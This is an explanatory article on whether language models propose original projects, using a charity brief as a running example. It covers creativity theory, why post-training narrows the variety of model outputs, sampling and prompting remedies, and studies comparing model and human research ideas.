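# Do language models propose original projects? Recombination, written plans and physical work carried out through people

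## What the claim says and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer system trained to predict text. It can answer questions, write software and, on request, write project proposals. A project proposal states a goal, a reason for pursuing it and a sequence of steps that would take days or longer. These proposals usually read well, but people disagree about whether they contain original ideas and whether anyone could carry them out. The disagreement matters in practice because companies now connect language models to email, browsers and payment cards and leave them to work towards a goal for days at a time.

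Critics tend to argue that language models rearrange familiar material, so their plans are unoriginal and seldom lead to finished work in the physical world. This argument combines three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

The recombination claim is that language models mostly recombine existing material. Recombination means joining or adapting existing parts to make something, which may or may not be new as a whole. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) make a version of this claim about scientific research. They argue that models asked for novel ideas tend to interpolate between fashionable concepts and themes that already recur in the literature. Testing this requires comparing what models write with existing text and with what people write in response to the same request.

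The choice claim is that models do not choose original projects when they are free to choose. It concerns open-ended tasks, in which the model must decide what to do as well as how to do it. If a mathematician picks a theorem and a model finds a surprising proof, the proof is evidence about how the model solves problems but hardly any evidence about how it chooses them.

The execution claim holds that a good written plan does not show an ability to get physical work done. It is a claim about what counts as evidence, and it may well apply to human planners too. One can test it by having someone carry out the plan and then rating the idea again. The ideation-execution gap is any fall in the rating between proposal and completion.

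### From predicted text to physical work

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The charity booked the village", "hall" gets a high probability and "volcano" gets one close to zero. Software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, so a plan of several pages takes a few thousand draws. Developers train the model by running it over an enormous quantity of mostly human writing and adjusting its internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable, without writing rules about particular subjects.

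Post-training comes after this stage. The model produces answers, something scores them, and the developers adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Some scores come from people who say which of two answers they prefer. Others come from a checker, meaning a program, experiment or person that can tell whether a plan or result is correct. Computer code is easy to check because one can run it. A plan to help older people has no checker that gives a result within hours, and this difference affects what training favours.

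An agent is a language model connected to tools and left to take many steps towards a goal. The model writes a command, for example to send an email. The surrounding software sends the email and adds the reply to the model's text, and the model continues from there. Because it acts only through text and data, an agent without a robot body cannot unlock a hall or carry chairs, and it cannot sign a lease in its own right. It needs a human intermediary, a person who carries out physical or legal acts that an agent asks for and cannot perform itself. Intermediaries use their own judgement and may quietly fix a foolish instruction or misread a sensible one, so when a project goes well it can be hard to tell whether the agent or the intermediary was responsible.

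### One brief and three answers

Suppose a charity gives an agent $5,000, one part-time worker and eight weeks, and asks it to do something useful for older residents. The budget is limited, but the choice of project is almost entirely open.

A copied answer would be a weekly coffee morning with bingo in the church hall, a familiar format that only needs the agent to fill in the dates. It might also be the best use of the money. Whether an idea is copied depends on where it came from, regardless of how good it is.

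The agent might propose a recombined answer, such as a repair table at the pharmacy on the morning when most people collect their prescriptions. Volunteers would mend lamps and set up phones while people wait. Repair sessions and pharmacy queues both exist, and the proposal combines them because the people the charity wants to reach are already at the pharmacy.

A structurally new answer has to depart further from familiar examples. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) calls an output structurally novel on a feature if that feature differs in kind from its counterpart in familiar examples, not just in size, number or appearance. A dog with five legs doesn't qualify, since it still walks on legs, but a creature that rolls does. Moving the coffee morning to Thursday and adding chess doesn't qualify either, because it is still the same kind of event.

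In most charity projects, the money buys an activity or a service for residents. Suppose the agent proposes a different kind of use, in which the money guarantees the lifts to hospital that neighbours already offer. Older people hesitate to rely on these lifts because they will miss their appointment if the driver forgets. The charity announces the guarantee, the worker signs up drivers and answers a phone, and the fund pays for a taxi at once if a driver fails to appear. If all the drivers keep their word, most of the money is still there after eight weeks.

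A critic can still correctly describe the guarantee as a combination of insurance and neighbourly favours. Almost any idea can be broken down into older ideas, so the recombination claim is close to unfalsifiable if it means only that the ingredients are old. It becomes testable once its proponents specify which combinations models produce and what those combinations are supposed to be stale compared with.

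### New compared with what

Something is novel if it differs from a stated reference. The most widely used distinction between kinds of novelty comes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable, and distinguishes two senses of "new". An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's comparison is imaginative even though Shakespeare made it first.

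Language models make the choice of reference harder. A proposal can be compared with the training text, which outsiders can seldom search in full, with what the person who asked already knew, or with everything done before. Artiles and colleagues instead compare it with what a particular community could propose. They call an idea "cognitively available" if many researchers are in a position to propose it given their past work, and they estimate this from the topics that authors have combined in earlier papers. An idea that is unavailable in one field can be common in another. Many arguments about originality arise because people switch references without noticing. When the charity's director calls the pharmacy table new and a colleague remembers one from another town, both are right because they are using different references.

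Boden's other distinction concerns how new ideas arise, and it has three parts.

Combining puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Boden's cases include William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump and the cartoons that gave Ken Livingstone, then Mayor of London and known for keeping newts, a newt's crest and tail. The parts need an intelligible link between them, so a random combination, like that made by shaking marbles in a bag, does not count. For the pharmacy table, the waiting people are that link.

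Exploring takes place inside an existing style of thought, such as a school of painting or a branch of chemistry. Boden compares it to a drive with a road map, in which the driver leaves the motorway for a small road that was already on the map and finds a village. Discovering that a coffee morning works better as a cooked breakfast would be a modest example.

Transforming changes the map. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), Boden gives the example of benzene. Chemists who assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms could not have thought of benzene as a ring. When Friedrich von Kekulé closed the string, he made all of aromatic chemistry thinkable. There is a weak case for calling the guarantee fund a transformation too, because it drops the rule that a charity's money must buy something.

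Boden's account does not support ranking the three kinds of creativity with language models at the bottom. She holds that most of what historically creative artists and scientists do is exploration, and that Mozart and Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring spaces opened by rare moments of transformation. She draws no sharp line between exploration and transformation, since any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before. She also judged combination to be the hardest of the three for a computer, which makes "it only recombines" a stranger complaint than it first appears. A program can join stored ideas endlessly, but producing and pruning the combinations so that many of them are worth having takes the broad knowledge of the world that an adult builds up over a lifetime, which no program of 2009 had. Training on a large share of the world's writing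 has plausibly removed much of that obstacle, though whether the models prune well is still an open question.

### What people do

The complaint also assumes a human standard, and people rely heavily on what they already know. In the 1990s the psychologist Thomas Ward asked participants to imagine a creature living on another planet. Most of the creatures had the basic features of Earth animals, and according to Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen this was true for professional science-fiction writers as well as college students. Ward proposed that people who invent a new member of a category reuse features of the members they have seen. Raters found the work more original when participants approached the task abstractly, without starting from a particular animal. The pattern is so consistent that later researchers scored drawings against it. *Cultural Variations in Evaluation of Creative Work*,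 which compared Russian and Emirati participants, coded drawings for left-right symmetry, two eyes and four limbs, the features that appear in most people's creatures. Psychologists call this tendency structured imagination. Language models given the same task also show it, though less than a sample of crowd workers did.

Inventing an animal in a few minutes is very different from serious creative work, so evidence from science helps. Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, analysed 17.9 million research papers. They recorded which two journals each pair of works in a paper's reference list came from, and counted how often each pair of journals occurred across all papers published in the same year. They then shuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's citation totals fixed, to estimate how often each pair would occur by chance. The comparison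 gives a z score, which is positive for pairs that are more common than expected by chance and negative for those that are rarer. In 1980, the pairing of the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* with *Experientia* was conventional, with a score of 21.55, while its pairing with *Life Sciences* scored −17.67.

Each paper therefore has a distribution of z scores. The median measures how conventional its sources are overall, and the tenth percentile shows whether its more unusual pairings are rarer than chance. Uzzi and colleagues called a paper a hit if it ranked in the top 5 per cent by citations eight years after publication, so the base rate is 5 in 100. The hit rates for papers from 1990 to 2000 were as follows.

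| Hits per 100 papers | Unusual pairings present | Unusual pairings few or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Main body of sources highly conventional | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Main body of sources less conventional | 5.33 | 2.05 |

The most successful mixture is a very conventional set of sources with a few odd pairings. Citations measure influence, which only partly overlaps with originality, and journal pairs are a rough stand-in for ideas. A startling experiment with an ordinary bibliography would look conventional by this method. The correlation also doesn't show that adding an odd reference improves a paper. But the result does rule out the idea that important human work draws mainly on unfamiliar combinations.

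Showing that a model's plan consists of familiar parts does not settle whether the plan is original, because human plans consist of familiar parts too. A critic needs to show something more specific, either that people given the same request depart further from the familiar, or that models produce the probable combinations and miss the rare good ones. The claim in Artiles and colleagues is of this more specific kind, since it is about which regions of the literature models draw on.

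### One idea and a set of ideas

The novelty of an idea is also distinct from the diversity of a set of answers. Diversity is how much answers to the same request differ from one another, so a single answer can't have it.

The study by Artiles and colleagues shows why the two need separate measurements. Each method they compared produced 300 research ideas, each combining three building blocks from a catalogue of 273 that the researchers had distilled from published papers. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct ideas in a set from how much the ideas overlap. For 300 ideas, the score ranges from 1, if all are identical, to 300, if no two share a building block. A set of ten unrelated ideas, each repeated thirty times, would score 10. Their own method, which searches for coherent combinations that few researchers are in a position to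 propose, gave a more diverse set than two leading language models did. Human experts rating ideas one at a time gave its ideas the same average as those of the strongest competitor, so the individual ratings alone would not have revealed the difference in diversity.

The same thing can happen with the charity's brief. Suppose two hundred charities send it to the same model and nearly all of them receive the pharmacy repair table. Every director may truthfully report a sensible idea that was new to the organisation, and the repetition doesn't matter to any one charity. But a foundation that funds all two hundred projects would learn a lot about repair tables and little about other kinds of project.

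## Why training favours familiar combinations

If language models propose the same repair table to two hundred charities, the repetition could have arisen at several points between the training text and the finished proposal. Researchers have suggested that prediction favours common text, that the people who rate answers prefer familiar ones, that the usual training method handles hidden plans badly, and that writing leaves out failures and practical know-how. The evidence for these explanations ranges from a short proof about raters to little more than a plausible story about know-how.

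### Common continuations

If most of the plans for older residents in the training text involve coffee mornings, a model trained to predict that text will give coffee mornings a high probability. But a model that matched its training text perfectly would still propose a rare project about as often as people write about it, so anyone who asked enough times would see it. Prediction alone therefore explains why one answer is usually familiar, but not why a hundred answers should be less varied than the training text.

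Real models give a narrower range of answers than that. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. Valparaíso is surely not the city people write about most, so frequency in the training text can't be the whole explanation.

They examined next-token probabilities across 14 models to find out how variety is lost. They took an unfinished answer, listed the candidates for the next token, let the model complete the text after each one, and had another model judge whether the result was acceptable. A few acceptable tokens had most of the probability. Many others had tiny probabilities and were ranked among unacceptable tokens. Software often discards every token below some cutoff, but a strict cutoff removes many acceptable tokens and a loose one keeps unacceptable ones.

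These losses multiply over a long answer. If each of 20 choices keeps 90% of the acceptable continuations, only 12% of the acceptable answers remain reachable. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove more generally that if enough positions in a text force the trade-off, any cutoff rule that keeps answers reliably acceptable excludes most of the acceptable answers, and the share it can reach shrinks exponentially with the number of such positions. The theorem depends on that condition, and they measured the trade-off only three tokens deep. Larger models did slightly better overall, but they didn't reliably keep more of the acceptable tokens under a strict cutoff. The study shows where in the calculation variety disappears, but because the sample included post-trained models, it leaves open which stage of training is responsible.

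### Raters who prefer familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the narrowing to the people who score answers during post-training. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge easily read text as truer and better. If raters' scores reflect these tendencies, post-training will pass them on to the model.

The effect can be derived in a few lines. Let p(y) be the probability of an answer y before post-training and q(y) its probability afterwards. Let r(y) be how useful the answer really is. Suppose that raters add a bonus for familiarity, with weight α:

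score(y) = r(y) + α log p(y)

The logarithm of p(y) stands in for familiarity because a model trained on an enormous amount of text gives typical text a high probability. Developers don't simply maximise the score, since the model might drift into strange text that happens to score well. They maximise the average score minus a penalty, β × KL(q, p). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over answers drawn from q. It is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise, so β sets the price of moving away from the original model. The best possible q is then

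q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(score(y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof of this standard result. A quick way to see it is to scale the right-hand side so that it sums to 1 and call the result t. The quantity that developers maximise then rearranges into a constant minus β × KL(q, t), which is largest when q equals t.

Now put the raters' score into the formula. Because exp(α log p(y)/β) is the same as p(y) raised to the power α/β, the result is

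q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r(y)/β)

If raters don't prefer familiar answers, α is zero and the exponent is 1. Any positive α raises the exponent above 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones among those that are equally useful.

Suppose the model has five equally useful proposals for the charity's brief, and α is twice β, so the exponent is 3. The right-hand column shows each probability cubed and divided by the sum of the cubes, 0.055.

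| Proposal | Before post-training | After, with exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly coffee morning | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Friendly phone calls | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Smartphone lessons | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Pharmacy repair table | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Guaranteed lifts to hospital | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The bias raises the chance that ten draws never produce the guaranteed lifts from 35% to 83%. Of 200 charities, about 20 would receive that proposal without the bias and about 4 with it. A large enough advantage in usefulness can still overcome the bias. To become as likely as the coffee morning, the guaranteed lifts would need an advantage in r of 3.3β, compared with 1.1β without the bias.

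The algebraic result is certain if scores have this form and training reaches the optimum, but whether raters have a positive α has to be measured. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from 6,874 pairs of answers in a public collection of ratings, where both answers in each pair had the same score for correctness. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which model supplied the probabilities.

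Those estimates are good evidence for the direction of the effect, but they don't give its size. Equally correct answers can differ in usefulness, and a familiar phrasing may simply be clearer. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, the average is 1/200 of the total, so the measured α can't be put directly into the formula, and the exponent of 3 is only an illustration.

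Another explanation does not depend on biased raters. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximising average reward. If one proposal scores 8.1 and another 8.0, always giving the first yields the highest average, and the KL penalty weakens this pressure without removing it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that common outcomes receive less. The two explanations are compatible, because a small β in the formula above also concentrates probability on the top-scoring answers.

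In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked for the stage of training at which a model's answers lose their variety. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers release a copy after each stage. They tested 13 copies on 15 kinds of task, drawing 16 answers to each prompt and measuring how much the answers differed in meaning.

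One line of models, called Think, first imitated about 2.3 million worked answers written by two other models. Another, called Instruct, started from the resulting model and imitated a broader set of examples. Both lines then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from rewards for results that a program could check. The RL-Zero models skipped the first two stages and learned directly from rewards. The table gives the average change in diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

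| Line | Imitating examples | Better and worse pairs | Rewards | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93 |

Think lost most of its diversity before the preference stage began, so the raters' taste can explain only part of the loss. Their taste may still have had an indirect effect, because the two models that wrote the examples had already been through post-training. Instruct's loss of 23 points fits the rater explanation better, although a language model judged some of those pairs. RL-Zero's result suggests that rewards alone don't necessarily destroy diversity. But on a set of school mathematics problems, Instruct lost 37% of the original diversity during the reward stage, which fits the rival explanation better. All the models were small and belonged to one family, so the proportions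 may well differ in other models.

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. On the mathematics problems, Think was right on 93% of single attempts, compared with 56% for the original model. Across six tasks with checkable answers, the share of the narrowing that remained when only correct answers were compared varied widely, including 83% for following precise instructions and 38% for one set of programming problems. On fiction prompts, Think's wording was more varied than the original model's, but its stories were more alike in meaning. Two proposals can therefore describe the same project in different words.

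### Plans that come before the first word

Another explanation concerns tasks in which the writer must decide early on something that appears late in the text. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." as an example. Whoever invents it has to connect spies and shoes through "sneakers" before writing the question, even though the word comes last. Many projects also require this kind of planning. The charity can promise that nobody will miss a hospital appointment only because it has already decided to set aside money for taxis.

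In ordinary training, the model predicts each token from the true earlier tokens. When it has to predict "sneakers", it already has "spies" and "shoes", so it can learn to predict the last word as whatever links the other two. It gets no practice at choosing the link first. Nagarajan and colleagues call this shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues.

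They tested the idea on toy tasks, where they could check every output. In one task, each training example names two children from an invented network and then their shared parent. The efficient method is to choose a parent before writing anything and then name two of its children. With m parents who have n children each, learning this method takes on the order of m × n examples. A model that has learned the shortcut must learn which child can follow which, and that takes on the order of m × n² examples. For 100 parents with 20 children each, that is roughly 2,000 examples with the efficient method and 40,000 with the shortcut.

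In another task, the model must produce triangles, meaning three points in a network that are all connected to one another. In the remaining two, it must produce scrambled lists of links that join up into a circle or a line. Unlike in the task with parents and children, no order of the tokens would remove the difficulty in these three tasks, because every part depends on all the others. The score was the share of outputs that obeyed the hidden rule, did not appear in the training data and did not repeat another output.

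Nagarajan and colleagues compared ordinary training with a method that also makes the model predict all the tokens of an answer at once, without seeing the earlier ones. This method raised a two-billion-parameter model's scores on all four tasks, and nearly fivefold on the two that involved finding connections in a network. Models trained the ordinary way failed mostly by reproducing training examples. Diffusion models, which fill in a whole text gradually instead of writing from left to right, scored up to five times higher than a conventional model of similar size.

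This is direct evidence for the mechanism, but only on small, simplified tasks. The argument is about efficiency, so more training data should narrow the gap. Small conventional models gained little or nothing from predicting all the tokens at once. On news summaries, a more realistic task, the larger models became only slightly more diverse at equal quality, and the gain was not always visible. The experiments also left out models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model could put the taxi fund in its notes and then write the proposal around it. Nagarajan and colleagues doubt that writing out candidates is an efficient way to search a large space, but they did not test this. The hidden-plan explanation remains a conjecture for project proposals.

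### What people do not write down

The last explanation is that the training text is incomplete. People publish accounts of successful projects more readily than of abandoned ones, and a lot of practical knowledge is never written down. The charity's worker may know that the caretaker locks the hall at four, or that last year's lunch club closed because the bus times changed. A model without these facts has to write a plan that would suit an average town, and such a plan is likely to be familiar.

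Research funding is a small example of the gap in the record. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) wanted research proposals to compare with their model's. The US National Science Foundation publishes its awards but not the original proposals, so the researchers had a language model reconstruct plausible ones from award summaries, outcome reports and later papers. Every reconstruction describes a project that won funding, so rejected proposals and the reasons for rejecting them are missing.

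This example shows that records are incomplete, but not that the missing parts make models unoriginal. The web also holds many complaints, public inquiries and accounts of failed businesses. And leaving out past failures could just as easily make proposals bolder, since a model would have less evidence against the ideas that failed. Missing know-how better explains why plans fail in a real hall than why they resemble one another. Researchers could test the claim by training two models on the same text, adding detailed records of failed projects for only one of them, and comparing their proposals. Until someone runs such a test, this is the most speculative of the four explanations. The problem it describes may also be the easiest to fix in a particular case, because the person who writes the brief can include the caretaker's hours.

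### Searching beyond the likely answers

All four explanations concern what a model tends to produce, not what it can produce. The first reply to the pessimistic view is that familiar parts can be combined in very many ways. Artiles and colleagues catalogued 273 building blocks, which form 3,353,896 possible sets of three, while their collection held only 16,068 papers.

A large space of combinations is useful only if someone can find the good ones. Artiles and colleagues built their search using nothing published after 2024, then checked which combinations appeared in papers from 2025. The search selected less than 1% of the possibilities and recovered combinations from 2025 at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. For combinations they classed as strictly novel, the best figure was 3.24 times chance. The search can therefore anticipate some new work, but its advantage is much smaller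 for strictly novel combinations. It was also built specifically for this task, so its success doesn't mean that a language model would find the same combinations on request.

In this derivation, sharpening makes rare proposals harder to find by sampling but does not remove them. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* points out that the KL-penalised optimum gives non-zero probability to every option that had some to begin with. In the five-proposal example, reaching a 95% chance of seeing the guaranteed lifts at least once takes 29 draws before sharpening and 164 after it.

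This matters less when a program can check each answer, because 164 draws may then be very little work. On the school mathematics problems that Karouzos and colleagues used, the original model was right on 56% of single attempts, but at least one of its 16 attempts was correct on at least 94% of the problems. Searches with a checker have also produced new mathematical results. The charity's director has no such program, so someone would have to read 164 proposals, and the only conclusive test of any of them takes eight weeks and costs $5,000.

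A more direct remedy is to change how the software draws tokens. Most systems have a setting called temperature, which raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature and rescales the results. In the example, a temperature of 3 would exactly undo an exponent of 3. But software applies temperature to single tokens, not to whole proposals, so raising it makes nonsense more likely along with rare good ideas. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that higher temperatures moved probability away from the most likely tokens, but much of it went to unacceptable ones. Kargupta and colleagues likewise report that a higher temperature did not make their research agent more creative.

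Prompts are easier to change. *Verbalized Sampling* is named after its method, which asks the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and the probability of each. The reasoning is that a model asked for one joke will typically give a stock joke, while a model asked for a distribution will typically give a varied set. Zhang and colleagues report that the method produces 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct requests in creative writing. People who compared pairs of outputs also noticed the difference, although for jokes an ordinary request for a list achieved much of it. On a four-point scale of dissimilarity, jokes averaged 1.83 with direct requests, 2.93 with lists and 3.01 with probabilities. Asking for probabilities made more of a difference for poems, which averaged 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

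An independent test found less benefit from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added up the quality scores of all the distinct answers in a set and expressed the total as a percentage of the best possible total. On open-ended questions with 200 answers each, GPT-4o scored 24.8% when the prompt asked for as many answers as possible and 19.6% when it also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model scored 26.1% and 23.8% with the same two prompts. On simple questions with a fixed list of correct answers, asking for probabilities helped the Llama model slightly. *Verbalized Sampling* found larger gains for more capable models and tested some newer models than these, so the two papers' results do not directly contradict each other. Together, they suggest that much of the benefit comes from asking for many answers at once.

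Asking for a long list can lower the quality of the answers. In the same study, Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers to each question, either one at a time or as a list. For a model picked at random from 18, the list raised the number of distinct answers from 13.7 to 27.8 but lowered the average quality score from 4.9 to 3.7. On another set of questions, the answers also became about two thirds shorter. Shorter answers may be harmless for jokes, but a project proposal cut by two thirds could easily lose the steps that make it a plan.

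Using several models also helps. The best single model in the study scored 23.8% on a set of real users' questions. Choosing the best model for each question with hindsight would have raised the score to 33.0%. A program trained to make that choice in advance scored 26.3%, about a quarter of the possible gain.

Developers can also train for variety. Kargupta and colleagues built an agent that develops a research proposal in up to five steps. At each step it can search the literature, stage a debate or reverse an assumption, and it chooses how adventurous to be. During training, a language model scored the finished proposals for distance from earlier work, feasibility and relevance. The trained agent's proposals covered a 27.8% wider range of research directions than those of the model it was trained from. Each proposal describes several years of work, and the feasibility scores are a language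 model's ratings of the written plans.

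## Comparing models' proposals with existing text and with human proposals

Researchers can test the recombination claim by comparing models' writing with existing text, with people's proposals in the same situation, or with other models' writing. In most of these comparisons, models give a narrower range of answers than people do. But the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers word the request and which people they compare the models with, and in one test the models' answers departed further from the familiar than the people's did.

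### Searching the web for a model's phrases

The most literal version of the recombination claim is that models stitch together phrases from the web. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) devised the Creativity Index to test this in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*. Their program, DJ Search, finds snippets of a document that appear on the web word for word or almost word for word. The more of the document these snippets cover, the lower its Creativity Index.

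This measures wording, and unusual wording is a poor guide to creativity. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) examines a related measure, n-gram novelty, which is high when a text contains many short word sequences that do not occur in a reference collection. Expert writers made 8,618 judgements about whether expressions in human and model text were new, made sense and suited their context. They were more likely to find an expression creative if its wording was unusual, but they judged only about 9% of the most unusual quarter to be creative. In text by open models, but not in human text, more unusual wording also tended to suit its context less well.

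A new sentence can also describe an old idea. A model could propose the weekly coffee morning in sentences that nobody has written before, and DJ Search would find few matches. It could also propose the guaranteed lifts to hospital in stock phrases from grant applications and get a low score. Researchers can detect copying from text overlap, but a lack of overlap doesn't show that a project is original. To judge originality, they have to compare the ideas themselves.

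### Research ideas from the same reading list

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared language models' research ideas with those in 11,683 published papers. About half the papers came from three machine learning conferences and half from *Nature Communications*, a natural sciences journal. For each paper, a language model extracted the main idea and rewrote it as a short proposal with a motivation and a method. It also identified the earlier papers, six on average, that had most directly shaped the idea. Nine language models then each read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed a new idea in the same format.

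Another language model sorted every idea into categories in two ways. One label gives the reason for doing the research, and there are seven possibilities:

- findings that contradict one another
- a missing explanation
- assumptions that are too narrow
- missing evidence
- a risk of failure
- a shortage of resources, such as data or time
- separate bodies of work that nobody has linked

The other label gives the kind of method and also has seven possibilities: combining existing approaches, extending one to new conditions, making one more reliable, deriving a theory, measuring something, building something or searching for the best option. In the charity example, the pharmacy repair table links two separate things and combines them. A plan to restart last year's lunch club at an hour when the buses run would instead respond to a specific failure.

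Models linked and combined far more often than people did. The table gives the percentage of ideas in each group, with the lowest and highest percentages among the nine models.

| | Human papers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Reason is to link separate work, all papers | 12.1 | 47.1–64.2 |
| Machine learning only | 14.0 | 58.7–82.3 |
| Natural sciences only | 10.2 | 24.3–54.2 |
| Method is to combine approaches, all papers | 5.1 | 22.5–38.7 |
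| Machine learning only | 6.6 | 35.5–59.9 |
| Natural sciences only | 3.4 | 8.8–19.5 |

To compare all seven categories at once, Chen and colleagues used the total variation distance. If p(c) is the share of human ideas in category c and q(c) is the model's share, the distance is

½ × Σ |p(c) − q(c)|

where the sum runs over the categories. It equals the share of the model's ideas that would have to change category to match the human pattern. If people proposed activities and services equally often and a model proposed 80% activities, the distance would be 0.3, because 30 of every 100 proposals would have to change. For the reasons behind the research, the nine models' distances ranged from 0.348 to 0.521. For methods they were smaller, from 0.211 to 0.391.

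Almost all of the distance between a model's reasons and people's can come from a single category. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave linking as the reason for 49.7% of its ideas, 37.6 percentage points more than people did, and its total distance was 38.2 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows the same pattern. If these two models gave linking only as often as people do and spread the surplus across the other reasons in the right proportions, their reasons would look much like those in human papers.

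Chen and colleagues also measured how evenly each source spread its ideas over the categories, using normalised entropy:

−Σ p(c) log p(c) / log 7

The score is 0 if every idea falls into one category and 1 if all seven are equally common. For reasons, people scored 0.926, equivalent to about six equally common categories, and the models scored 0.550 to 0.758, equivalent to roughly three to four and a half. For methods, people scored 0.920 and the models 0.723 to 0.879.

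Poor quality does not fully explain the narrowness. The labelling model also rated how precisely each idea identified a bottleneck, on a scale from 0 to 3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.60 and the human papers 2.56, yet about 47% of Claude's ideas set out to link separate work.

Chen and colleagues compared human ideas with ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash by having a model reduce each idea to one sentence and then counting the main verbs. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of the two models' ideas and 2.35% of the human ones, while "replace" was the main verb in 0.9% and 9.1%, respectively. People more often changed one part of an existing method, while the models joined one popular technical concept to another.

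The problem got worse when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Qwen3-8B's share of linking ideas rose from 49.7% to 71.1%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 52.2% to 59.1%. Both models also produced more linking ideas when given summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts. These results don't rule out that reasoning helps with other creative tasks.

The labels are reasonably trustworthy. Two of the researchers checked 150 of them, and their agreement with the labelling model was 0.84 for reasons and 0.81 for methods, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They saw each label before judging it, which made agreement easier, but labelling errors would still have to be very large to turn 12% into 50%.

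### Did the prompt invite the answer?

More seriously, the task may encourage the model to link the abstracts. Someone given six abstracts and asked for one coherent idea will naturally look for a connection between them. The prompt also described the model as skilled at "synthesizing ideas" and included instructions to "synthesize the research gap", which is close to asking for the behaviour the study found.

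Chen and colleagues tried a second prompt on two models, replacing "synthesizing" with "generating" and asking the model to "describe" the gap. The share of linking ideas fell from 49.7% to 44.9% for Qwen3-8B and rose from 52.2% to 54.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the word "synthesize" explains little of the result. But the second prompt still told the models to analyse the supplied papers, identify research gaps and base the idea only on those papers. The experiment therefore did not test the effect of those instructions.

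The difference between fields suggests that the arrangement, too, is only part of the explanation. With the original prompt, Qwen3-8B gave linking as the reason for 73.8% of its machine learning ideas but only 24.3% of its natural science ideas. A prompt that simply forced models to link papers should have done so in both fields. The models must also be responding to the subject matter, perhaps because machine learning papers are so often presented as combinations of methods.

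The human researchers could also draw on failed experiments, conversations and years of practical knowledge, and they didn't start from a list of six papers that someone else had chosen. Their ideas had survived months of work and peer review, whereas each model wrote a single first draft. Quite possibly, reviewers reject many human papers that merely join two methods, so that few are published.

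A direct control would be to give researchers the same abstracts and prompt for an afternoon and sort their ideas the same way. If the researchers also linked separate work half the time, the task would explain most of the gap. Without that control, the study is good evidence of how models respond to a reading list, which matters because many research agents start from one. It is weaker evidence of what models would propose if they could investigate a problem first. An agent that spent a week answering the charity's phone might learn about the bus times and have a specific problem to fix.

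### Predicting what researchers will do next

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models more freedom by letting agents search a collection of literature, up to the end of 2025, from four research fields: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (programs that predict how an environment will respond to actions) and automated research. Each agent had 20 steps to search, take notes and write a research proposal. The researchers collected more than 90,000 proposals from six language models and compared them with papers that people in the same fields published between January and August 2026.

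They compared citations and ideas separately. For citations, they divided the number of works that both documents cite by the number that at least one of them cites. Two papers that each cite ten works and share four would score 4/16, or 0.25. They paired each proposal with its most similar human paper and each human paper with its most similar proposal, then combined the two averages. A set of proposals scores well only if each one resembles a real paper and together they cover most of what the real papers drew on.

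To compare ideas, a language model summarised each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each human paper, a program retrieved the five most similar proposals, and another model judged whether any of them matched the paper under each heading. Rare matches, such as a shared research plan, counted for more than common ones.

Human papers from 2026 don't match one another closely on these measures either, scoring 16% to 21% on citations and 11% to 14% on ideas, depending on the field. Zhong and colleagues call these scores the human level. On average, the agents reached about 26% of that level for citations and 18% for ideas, and no model's set of proposals in any field reached half of it on either measure.

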